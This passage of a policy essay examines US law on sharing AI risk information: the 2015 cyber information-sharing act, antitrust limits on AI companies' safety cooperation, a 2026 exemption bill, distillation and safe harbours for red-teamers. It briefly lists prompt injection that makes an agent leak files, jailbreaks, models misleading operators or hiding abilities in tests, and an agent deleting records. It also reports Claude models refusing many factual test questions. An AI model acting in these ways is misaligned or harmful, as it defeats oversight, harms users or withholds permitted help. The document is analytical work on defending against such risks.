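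The antitrust risk was probably smaller than the lawyers feared. Banks had shared warnings through an industry centre since 1999, and in 2000 the Justice Department had cleared a similar plan for energy companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which supports a similar law for AI, concedes that the Act may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed. The Act's main benefit was certainty, since an engineer could now send a warning without first asking a lawyer to weigh its effect on competition.

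### What the Act protects

The Act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is whatever is necessary to describe or identify a threat or a security weakness, such as the internet address an attacker is using. A defensive measure is something that detects or counters a threat, such as a rule for blocking a malicious file. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that shares either kind for a cybersecurity purpose gets several protections:

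- Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging this information or helping each other deal with a threat. The exemption extends to state antitrust law, which the 2014 statement could not do, and it defeats private antitrust claims as well. Price-fixing and swapping customer lists remain illegal.
- Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing information in line with the Act. For sharing with the federal government, this protection applies only if the company goes through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Data Protection Report's *U.S. Government Publishes CISA Guidance for Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2016). A company that contacts only the FBI takes a bigger risk. The Act also doesn't stop customers from suing over the attack itself.
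- Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the information through federal or state public records requests. Sharing it with the government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection either.
- Regulators generally cannot use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities. They can use it when writing rules to prevent cyber attacks, and they can still act on evidence they find elsewhere.

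In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that removes it. In a scam email, for example, the sender's address may be part of the threat, but the names of the employees who received it usually aren't.

### How one warning reaches other companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, runs a free system called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Suppose a company's web server logs show that someone at a particular internet address is checking whether the company has fixed a recent software flaw. This is one of the examples in DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The warning would travel as follows:

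1. The company records the address and the flaw, and removes unrelated personal details, such as the names of customers in the same logs.
2. It puts the warning into a standard format that computers can read and sends it to AIS. It could also use a web form or email, or go through an industry centre that passes the warning on.
3. Software at AIS looks for personal information and refers doubtful cases to a person. CISA also removes the company's name.
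4. AIS sends the warning to participants' computers in real time, with a score for how well other sources support it.
5. A second company's software looks for the address in its own logs and may block it.

Automated sharing can be much faster than aviation reporting, where analysts read every account. It works best for simple facts, such as an attacker's internet address. But a company that receives the address can't learn from it what the attacker wanted, and the attacker can switch to a new one within hours.

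### Did sharing increase?

CISA's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG).

| Year | Participants in AIS | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
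| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The growth up to 2020 may be less encouraging than it looks, because the inspector general couldn't verify the totals for 2019 and 2020. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and the documents they supplied were incomplete and contradictory. Sharing then collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns.

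The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the 2024 total of 10.3 million apparently counts the same indicators twice. Without this platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, more than in 2023 but far below the peak.

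The number of participants probably understates how many organisations use AIS. The platform passes on warnings from its own customers, and many companies and agencies receive AIS data through other services. Even so, AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. It would be hard to justify that cost by the number of indicators shared, since a million outdated addresses may be less useful than one good description of an attack.

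Companies also share through private groups, which the figures leave out. Industries such as banking and electricity have their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and security companies share through the Cyber Threat Alliance. Some companies may have left AIS because these groups served them better. The evidence therefore shows that the Act did not give the government's system lasting growth, but not whether it increased sharing overall.

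### Why legal protection was not enough

In the earlier incident-report example, legal protection cut the company's cost of filing from 6 to 1 but gave it no benefit in return. AIS has the same problem, because participants receive warnings whether or not they contribute any, while contributing takes staff time and suitable software. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found that smaller companies and agencies often lacked both. The Cyber Threat Alliance addresses the missing incentive by requiring its members to contribute.

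The Act also did not ensure that the warnings were useful. The eight AIS participants interviewed for the inspector general's 2022 review generally found that the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Some flagged harmless activity as malicious, which can lead a company to block legitimate traffic. Anonymity makes these problems worse because a recipient can't ask the company that sent the warning what it saw.

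CISA upgraded the system in 2022 and added the scores, but complaints continued. In the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, the Commerce Department reported that many AIS indicators lacked context. One Treasury security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that received too many poorly sorted warnings.

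Participants in the inspector general's 2025 review were more positive and described AIS as useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants asked for feedback gave any, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Sharing clearly helped in some cases, such as after hackers compromised SolarWinds software that many government agencies used. Shared samples of the malicious code allowed CISA and a military cyber team to trace where it came from. This tracing took skilled analysts, whereas AIS was short of staff and lost two contractor positions in August 2021.

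The Act also did not completely remove the fear of legal trouble. The Justice Department reported that some companies still believed sharing might raise antitrust issues, despite the explicit exemption. Some also thought that cooperating with law enforcement might lead to trouble with regulators. At least the fear of helping a prosecution seems exaggerated, since senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case that used information shared under the Act as evidence, though the department doesn't keep count.

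### What happened when the Act expired

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and let it expire on September 30, 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) explained that companies could still share information, but the Act protected only exchanges made before it expired. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to check immediately whether they could continue sharing.

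Congress restored the Act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. A law signed on February 3 extended it to September 30, 2026, and backdated the renewal to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The backdating helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, though they couldn't have counted on it. Another temporary extension moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, and Congress had not agreed on a longer one by early December.

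The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to adopt the House's renewal. The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure on social media companies. That dispute has little to do with warnings about hackers, but because of it, companies don't know whether the Act will still protect them in a few months.

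There is little evidence about what companies did during the lapse. Cybersecurity Dive warned that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of about two months, but it gave no figure for how many had stopped. A year after the original expiry, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". His account is fairly credible because he wants Congress to renew the Act and would have had reason to exaggerate the harm. He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

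CISA could test this by comparing contributions to AIS before, during and after the six-week gap in autumn 2025. The results would be hard to interpret because the federal government was shut down for almost the same period. The Cyber Threat Alliance's records would be easier to interpret because the alliance is a private group.

If Daniel is right, legal protection matters more for starting to share than for continuing, because established members already trust each other and have paid for the necessary systems. Most sharing between AI developers is at an early stage, so they would probably need protection that lasts for years. An expiry date would give Congress a chance to fix a law that worked badly, but an early one would give cautious lawyers a good reason to delay sharing.

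### Why the Act misses most AI safety data

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that could, without authorisation, harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. Much of what AI developers know about risk is unrelated to this kind of harm.

| AI safety data | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
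| Hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent leak private files | Yes | It is a way to defeat a security control |
| A software flaw that a model finds during testing | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| An AI agent deletes records that it had permission to edit | Doubtful | Its access was authorised |
| A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon | No | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
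| A test in which a model misleads its operators | Usually not | Nobody's system or data need be under attack |
| A training method that makes a model more honest | No | It does not counter a cyber threat |

Some people read the Act more broadly. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that AI companies could already share relevant research under it, but recommends an explicit exemption because the question is uncertain. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He also wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A distiller may do this through ordinary accounts without breaking into anything, and the Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement. A developer that relied on a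 broad reading would be in the same position as companies before 2015, with a plausible legal argument but no assurance that it would hold. A 2026 bill modelled on the Act would avoid this uncertainty by listing the AI risks it covers.

Even with wider definitions, AIS would not suit AI safety data. An internet address fits into a standard form, but an explanation of why a model deceived its testers may take pages and require an expert to interpret it. Privacy would also be harder to protect. All the agencies in the joint 2025 review reported receiving no notices about failures to remove unrelated personal information. That is a good record, though self-reported, but the agencies mostly handled technical data. A report of AI misuse may need to include a long private conversation.

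The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a separate AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. DHS would lead it, working with the model-testing office CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It is unclear whether the centre has started work. A year after the plan, Just Security described the Frontier Model Forum as a channel for sharing among leading developers but did not mention the centre.

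Under the plan, the centre would mainly spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. These operators could use a warning that criminals had found a way to hijack a popular AI agent, and the Act would probably protect whoever sent it. A developer with evidence that its model hides its abilities during tests would need to report it elsewhere, under the protection of a different law.

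## Antitrust law and the sharing of risk information among AI companies

The largest American AI developers already share some information about risk, without special legal protection, through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also manages the AI Safety Fund. But the Forum's director says members avoid certain discussions because of antitrust law. A bill from July 2026 would exempt those discussions and would also let rivals agree to delay a new model. Allowing rivals to agree on delays is a much bigger change than allowing their engineers to share information, and it needs a separate justification.

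### What the Forum's members share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out three categories of information they can exchange.

| Category | Examples | What else a rival might learn |
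|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | How the owner built its safeguards |
| Threats | Who is attacking, how, and what technical traces they leave | Which of the owner's products attract attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act autonomously | How advanced the owner's next model is |

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or prepare for incidents. This limit helps with antitrust law because it is meant to keep safety findings out of pricing and product planning. It is easier to apply to information about a jailbreak than to information about a capability. An executive who learns that a rival's next model is unusually good at hacking will still know it when setting a release date. In the race models described earlier, such knowledge can lead companies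 to cut corners.

The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples or figures. Outsiders can't tell whether members exchange their most worrying findings or only those they would have been happy to publish. A yearly count of reports in each category, combined across six companies, would help and would reveal little about any one of them.

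According to Just Security, the Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members, and it does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Chinese developers are also outside it. This matters because a jailbreak that works on several members' models may well work on other companies' models, and a small company has fewer people to look for it. The Forum hopes to include more frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

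### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But the two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own models refused much less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better.

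Unlike the Forum's exchanges, these tests produced public results. The commercial risk was also fairly low, because the models were already on sale and the results revealed little about either company's next release. The companies needed no antitrust exemption for the tests, which is some evidence that existing law leaves room for useful cooperation.

It is harder to say whether companies generally keep their promises to share. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House they would work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, including this one. The average was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%, but these totals don't measure the sharing promise separately. The scores also rely on what companies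 disclose publicly, so they could show that a company had joined a sharing group but not whether it had told the group anything important.

### Four kinds of cooperation under American law

American courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Price-fixing is the standard example, and courts often treat agreements to limit output the same way.

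Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim because the Supreme Court rejected it in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, hurried work and make buildings dangerous. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry seeking an exception has to ask Congress for it.

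Under antitrust law, AI developers can argue that sharing information about a flaw improves their products and gives customers a better choice. Supporters of a joint delay usually need to argue that competition makes developers careless and that they should therefore compete less, which the law does not accept as a defense.

| Act | Likely test | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
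| Telling a rival about a safeguard weakness | Rule of reason | Low | Discussing prices or release dates on the same call |
| Pooling test results | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Including recent results for unreleased models |
| Agreeing on a common safety standard | Usually the rule of reason | Moderate | Shutting out competitors, or promising not to sell anything below the standard |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | High | Covering most of the leading developers |

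Pooling test results carries more antitrust risk than sharing a warning about a single flaw because the results can show what each company will soon be able to sell. Courts worry more about such exchanges when there are few sellers and the information is recent, as would be the case in frontier AI. An intermediary could hold the raw results and tell members only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, much as MITRE keeps each airline's data from the others.

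Companies can use a common standard to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, an American maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, helped pack a standards meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit. Steel conduit makers said plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the company was not immune from antitrust liability. Large AI developers could similarly write a standard that only a company with a huge security team could meet.

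Cooperation on safety can also slow progress on safety. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI standard could similarly slow progress if participating companies treated it as a reason not to do better.

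Agreeing with rivals to delay a release carries the greatest legal risk, but companies can slow down without a private agreement about what to sell. Any developer can delay its own model. The government can require a delay if it has the legal power to do so, and companies can jointly lobby for a law that gives it that power.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also provides a route for joint research. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture are judged under the rule of reason and face only single damages instead of triple. Just Security argues that this rarely suits AI security, because researchers need to cooperate quickly and without formal contracts. The objection is fair for an engineer who finds a flaw and wants to tell a rival company the same day, but less convincing for a permanent programme of joint testing.

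### Distillation as a worked example

In adversarial distillation, a developer might open thousands of accounts under false names, ask a rival's model millions of questions, and train its own model on the answers. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence of large distillation campaigns by Chinese labs.

Distillation costs the original developer money, and it can also be a safety problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it. If another company copies the model's abilities and releases the copy for download, anyone can run it without those checks and cheaply remove its refusals through further training.

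Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to 4 to 6 months. UK AISI estimated that in mid-2026 downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months the year before. Neither figure isolates the effect of distillation, since Chinese labs also do a lot of their own research.

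Companies could respond together in several ways, with increasing legal risk:

1. One company spots a suspicious group of accounts and sends the others their network addresses and hashes of their prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so recipients can check whether they received the same prompts without seeing what anyone wrote. This is an exchange of technical information, and the risk is low.
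2. A second company finds the same pattern in its own records and decides by itself to close the accounts. This adds little risk, because the companies have not agreed on whom to serve.
3. All the companies agree to refuse service to everyone on a shared list. This could amount to a boycott, especially if the list included a legitimate start-up that competed with them.
4. The companies agree to offer their next models only to trusted partners for three months. This limits what they sell, so a court might find it illegal per se.

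The last step might be the most effective. A distiller that can't access one company's model can copy another of similar quality, so a developer that restricts its own release may lose sales without stopping the copying. Anthropic initially limited access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but the two companies decided separately.

According to Meserole, antitrust concerns have made Forum members cautious about even discussing ways to detect distillation, and they have not discussed ways to stop it at all. Some scepticism is reasonable, because Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Still, legal worry is a fairly believable explanation, since distillation hurts all of these companies and they would have little commercial reason to withhold a list of suspicious accounts from each other.

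AI companies seem too cautious about sharing information to identify distillers, who train their own models on the outputs of another company's model. Antitrust law is quite permissive about that kind of exchange, and a clear statement from the government might be enough to reassure the companies. But they would probably need a new law before they could safely agree to coordinated limits on releases.

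### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026, with two House members from the same parties. It borrows its basic approach from the 2015 cyber law but covers AI risks directly. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six:

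- Theft, distillation, weaponisation or other use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, that is likely to have serious effects on security or public health.
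- A substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system, including through deception involving the system.
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
- Vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, or that benefits one of the four countries.

This is much better suited to AI than the 2015 law. For example, a test in which a model misled its operators would often fall under the risk to human oversight, and a prompt that extracted instructions for a biological weapon would fall under the risk of weapons. But the list omits many ordinary harms, including bias, bad medical advice and most fraud. Companies that shared information about these harms would still depend on general antitrust law.

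#### What a company would have to prove

The bill protects companies that share information or help each other in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, show it was more likely than not) that it met these conditions. The 2015 law has no such explicit requirement. Even a company with a good defence might therefore have to go through an expensive lawsuit to establish it, which could leave cautious lawyers almost as worried as before.

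Although the bill says "exclusive," it allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. This exception may not cover warnings about distillation. A company that warns rivals about a Chinese distiller protects its own revenue as well as national security, and a plaintiff could argue that money was more than an insubstantial part of the reason. Congress could solve this by saying that the ordinary commercial benefit of preventing theft doesn't disqualify a company.

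The recipient must also use the information only for AI security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. A large developer could keep reports within a security team that has no say over prices or products. At a start-up with ten employees, the same person may handle security and make decisions about prices or products.

Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts remain illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). But the bill's clause keeping them illegal applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreements that limit the release or use of AI. In the distillation example, companies could share a list of suspicious accounts under the first part of the exemption, but if they agreed to ban everyone on it, they would probably have to use the part that covers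 delays and other limits.

#### Delays and notice to the Justice Department

Under the bill, companies that want to delay or limit AI together would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill puts no limit on how long the restriction could last.

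The notice would also stay secret, so customers might never learn that developers had agreed to hold back a product, or why. Some secrecy makes sense while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but permanent secrecy has little justification. A fixed end date and later publication would make the exemption easier to defend.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the arrangement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, a delay might increase those risks by giving a less careful developer time to catch up.

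Supporters had offered two earlier versions as amendments to the annual defence bill, and the wording changed in ways that mostly favoured the companies. Representative Bob Latta proposed the first (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), and Schiff and Banks proposed the second (Congressional Record, 2026).

| | House amendment, June | Senate amendment, July 13 | Bill, July 23 |
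|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits on delays | Sharing information to coordinate strategies | Sharing information to coordinate strategies | Coordinating and making agreements |
| Who receives notice | Attorney general and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Attorney general | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| How companies could lose protection for bad faith | Either agency decides they acted in bad faith | Attorney general decides they acted in bad faith | They fail to prove good faith in court |

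Under the earlier versions of the bill, a company that shared information in good faith could have lost its protection because a later attorney general took a different view. The final bill gives companies more certainty by leaving that decision to a court. But it also removes one of the two federal antitrust agencies from the process, which makes an objection to a bad agreement less likely.

#### Where the proposals stand

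PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) listed the Senate and House bills as before their chambers' Judiciary Committees soon after introduction. Both committees handle antitrust law, so an exemption in a defence bill would have bypassed the usual route.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8, and its announcement does not mention an AI exemption. The announcement describes the text as a product of the version the House passed on July 22 and the version the committee approved on June 16, almost a month before the Schiff and Banks amendment. If the final law has no exemption, supporters will have to rely on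 the separate bills.

An American exemption also would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Britain, where the same developers sell their models. American law might allow a company to agree to a worldwide delay, but the company could still face an investigation in Brussels.

### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors arrange it. Such an exemption would be much broader than one for sharing reports of jailbreaks, although people often confuse the two in public discussion.

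FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new competitors to enter, while an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a similar reaction from the administration after companies approached Congress and regulators about a slowdown.

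This is worth taking seriously even if the companies are sincere. Suppose two developers would each gain 5 from an extra month of testing because it would spare them an embarrassing failure. A developer that waits alone loses 8 in sales to its rival and ends up 3 worse off, so neither waits. If both wait, neither loses sales to the other and each gains 5.

Customers might lose 15 by waiting an extra month for the new models. If the extra testing prevents accidents that would have cost the public 10, the agreement is worth 5 + 5 + 10 − 15 = 5 overall. If it prevents accidents that would have cost only 2, the total is −3. The companies gain 10 between them in either case, so a regulator can't infer from their willingness to sign whether the delay is worthwhile.

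The same numbers also show that a complete ban on such agreements would block the good delay along with the bad one. A public authority could examine the evidence and decide whether a proposed delay was justified. This would be slower than a private agreement, and the government might lack the expertise, but it would be better than letting the companies decide for themselves. A short delay to fix a specific flaw is also much easier to justify than an open-ended slowdown of the whole industry.

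Just Security describes a narrower use for coordination. An executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but only if their rivals did too. The government would then at least see the models and could judge for itself whether the extra time was useful.

Ferguson's objection is weaker against information sharing, because competitors who learn about a jailbreak can all fix it and go on competing. The largest companies could still share valuable safety knowledge only among themselves and put smaller ones at a disadvantage. The Forum's current membership makes that a real concern, but the bill's exemption would be open to every company, which should make it easier for smaller developers to set up or join a group.

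### Would clearer guidance be enough?

The Forum's agreement and the OpenAI and Anthropic tests went ahead under existing law, so some sharing is presumably legal already and Congress might not need to act on it. A new exemption could do some harm if lawyers began to treat any sharing outside its six categories as forbidden.

The Justice Department and the FTC could instead explain how they would apply the current law. They issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024, which Just Security argues added to the uncertainty. However, the old guidelines would not have reassured frontier developers much, because the main safe harbour covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and the Forum's members together have far more.

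The agencies have asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. The research organisation RAND was among those that urged them to address AI security, as were the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. The institute and the Mercatus Center usually favour lighter regulation. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its analysis after the bill was introduced.

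The agencies can write guidance without Congress and revise it as the technology changes. For instance, they could state that they won't challenge companies for exchanging jailbreaks or signs of distillation, and give examples of conversations they might challenge. An engineer could then follow a written rule instead of waiting for a lawyer's opinion.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and their 2014 statement on cyber threats had the same weakness. The agencies could publish guidance now while Congress considers a narrow exemption for information sharing. Congress doesn't need to delay that exemption until everyone agrees about slowdowns.

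### Antitrust fear or commercial rivalry?

Developers have complained about antitrust law for years. Just Security reports that employees of leading companies often blame their lawyers in private, and the Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of different companies. This is mostly evidence of what people say, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for not cooperating. The Just Security article was also written by people with a stake in the question, who helped develop the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

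Publishing a finding carries very little antitrust risk because it involves no agreement with a rival. So if a company keeps a test result from the public as well as from its competitors, antitrust law probably isn't the main reason. The company may be worried about lawsuits, bad publicity or revealing its progress. The exception is information that would help attackers, such as an unfixed jailbreak. A company can't safely publish that, so legal limits on private sharing matter more.

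In the summer of 2025, when the joint tests took place, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude and accused it of breaking the terms of service, but said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety testing. Fierce competitors can evidently cooperate on safety when the terms are clear and neither reveals much about its next product.

How much antitrust law deters AI companies from sharing risk information therefore seems to depend on the information. The companies share an interest in stopping distillers and other outside attackers, so antitrust fear is probably an important obstacle to sharing reports about them. Rivalry and the fear of other lawsuits better explain why companies withhold information about embarrassing incidents and the capabilities of unreleased models, and an antitrust exemption would change little in those cases.

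One useful argument for the bill doesn't depend on which explanation is right. In the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Sunny Gandhi, co-director of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google is the only frontier developer among the bill's listed endorsers, so it isn't clear how much the others want that excuse removed. If the Forum began publishing yearly counts now, people could see whether an exemption led members to share more, and whether any increase included findings about their own models as well as reports about outsiders.

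## Safe harbours for outside researchers and for companies that disclose

The term "safe harbour" refers to two different protections in AI. One prevents a company from banning or suing outside researchers for testing its model in good faith. The other would give companies that publish certain information immunity from some lawsuits over harm their models cause. Protecting researchers helps them find flaws that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. Protecting companies may also lead them to disclose more, but it removes one of their reasons to fix the flaws.

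### What outside researchers risk

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to ask it to, and developers' terms of service usually forbid that. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe what might follow:

- The company may suspend the researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal.
- It may sue for breach of its terms.
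- It may also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Some violations are crimes.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

The risk of account suspension is much better documented than the legal risks. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had found that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened new accounts to finish the project. Another team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

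Nobody knows how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to study, or share sensitive findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on doing it.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue good-faith researchers under computer misuse or copyright laws, and would waive the terms of service that forbid their tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, let them appeal any penalty, and reinstate anyone it had banned by mistake.

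In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid damaging systems or looking at other people's data. The company could not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved for themselves. A promise that the company can withdraw whenever it dislikes the findings gives researchers little protection.

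A company can't promise researchers immunity from prosecution. Testing whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime, so only governments can make such research legally safe.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour for outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that some companies were sympathetic but several had indicated they would change nothing until the government forced them to.

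### The Copyright Office's decision

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI "trustworthiness" from section 1201. An official said the decision was no judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office's view was that the research probably doesn't break this law in the first place. It looked at three obstacles:

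- Accounts. A banned researcher who opens a new account and logs in with a valid password may be breaking the company's terms but has not broken a lock.
- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. Software that waits before trying again is complying with the limit.
- Safeguards. The model processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so a cleverly worded question doesn't disable anything.

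The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that researchers' real problem was companies' control of the servers that run their models, which no copyright exemption would change. This conclusion is fairly favorable to researchers, though a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which commented on the proposed exemption, thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

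The decision also suggests that the technical safe harbour is the more valuable half of the 2024 proposal, because a researcher with full legal protection still can't test a closed model without an account.

### How software researchers are better protected

Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Security researchers also have an exemption from section 1201, and many software companies promise not to sue them. Much of this protects a researcher who finds a way to steal customer data from a chatbot, but it may not protect someone who finds that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because that isn't obviously a security flaw.

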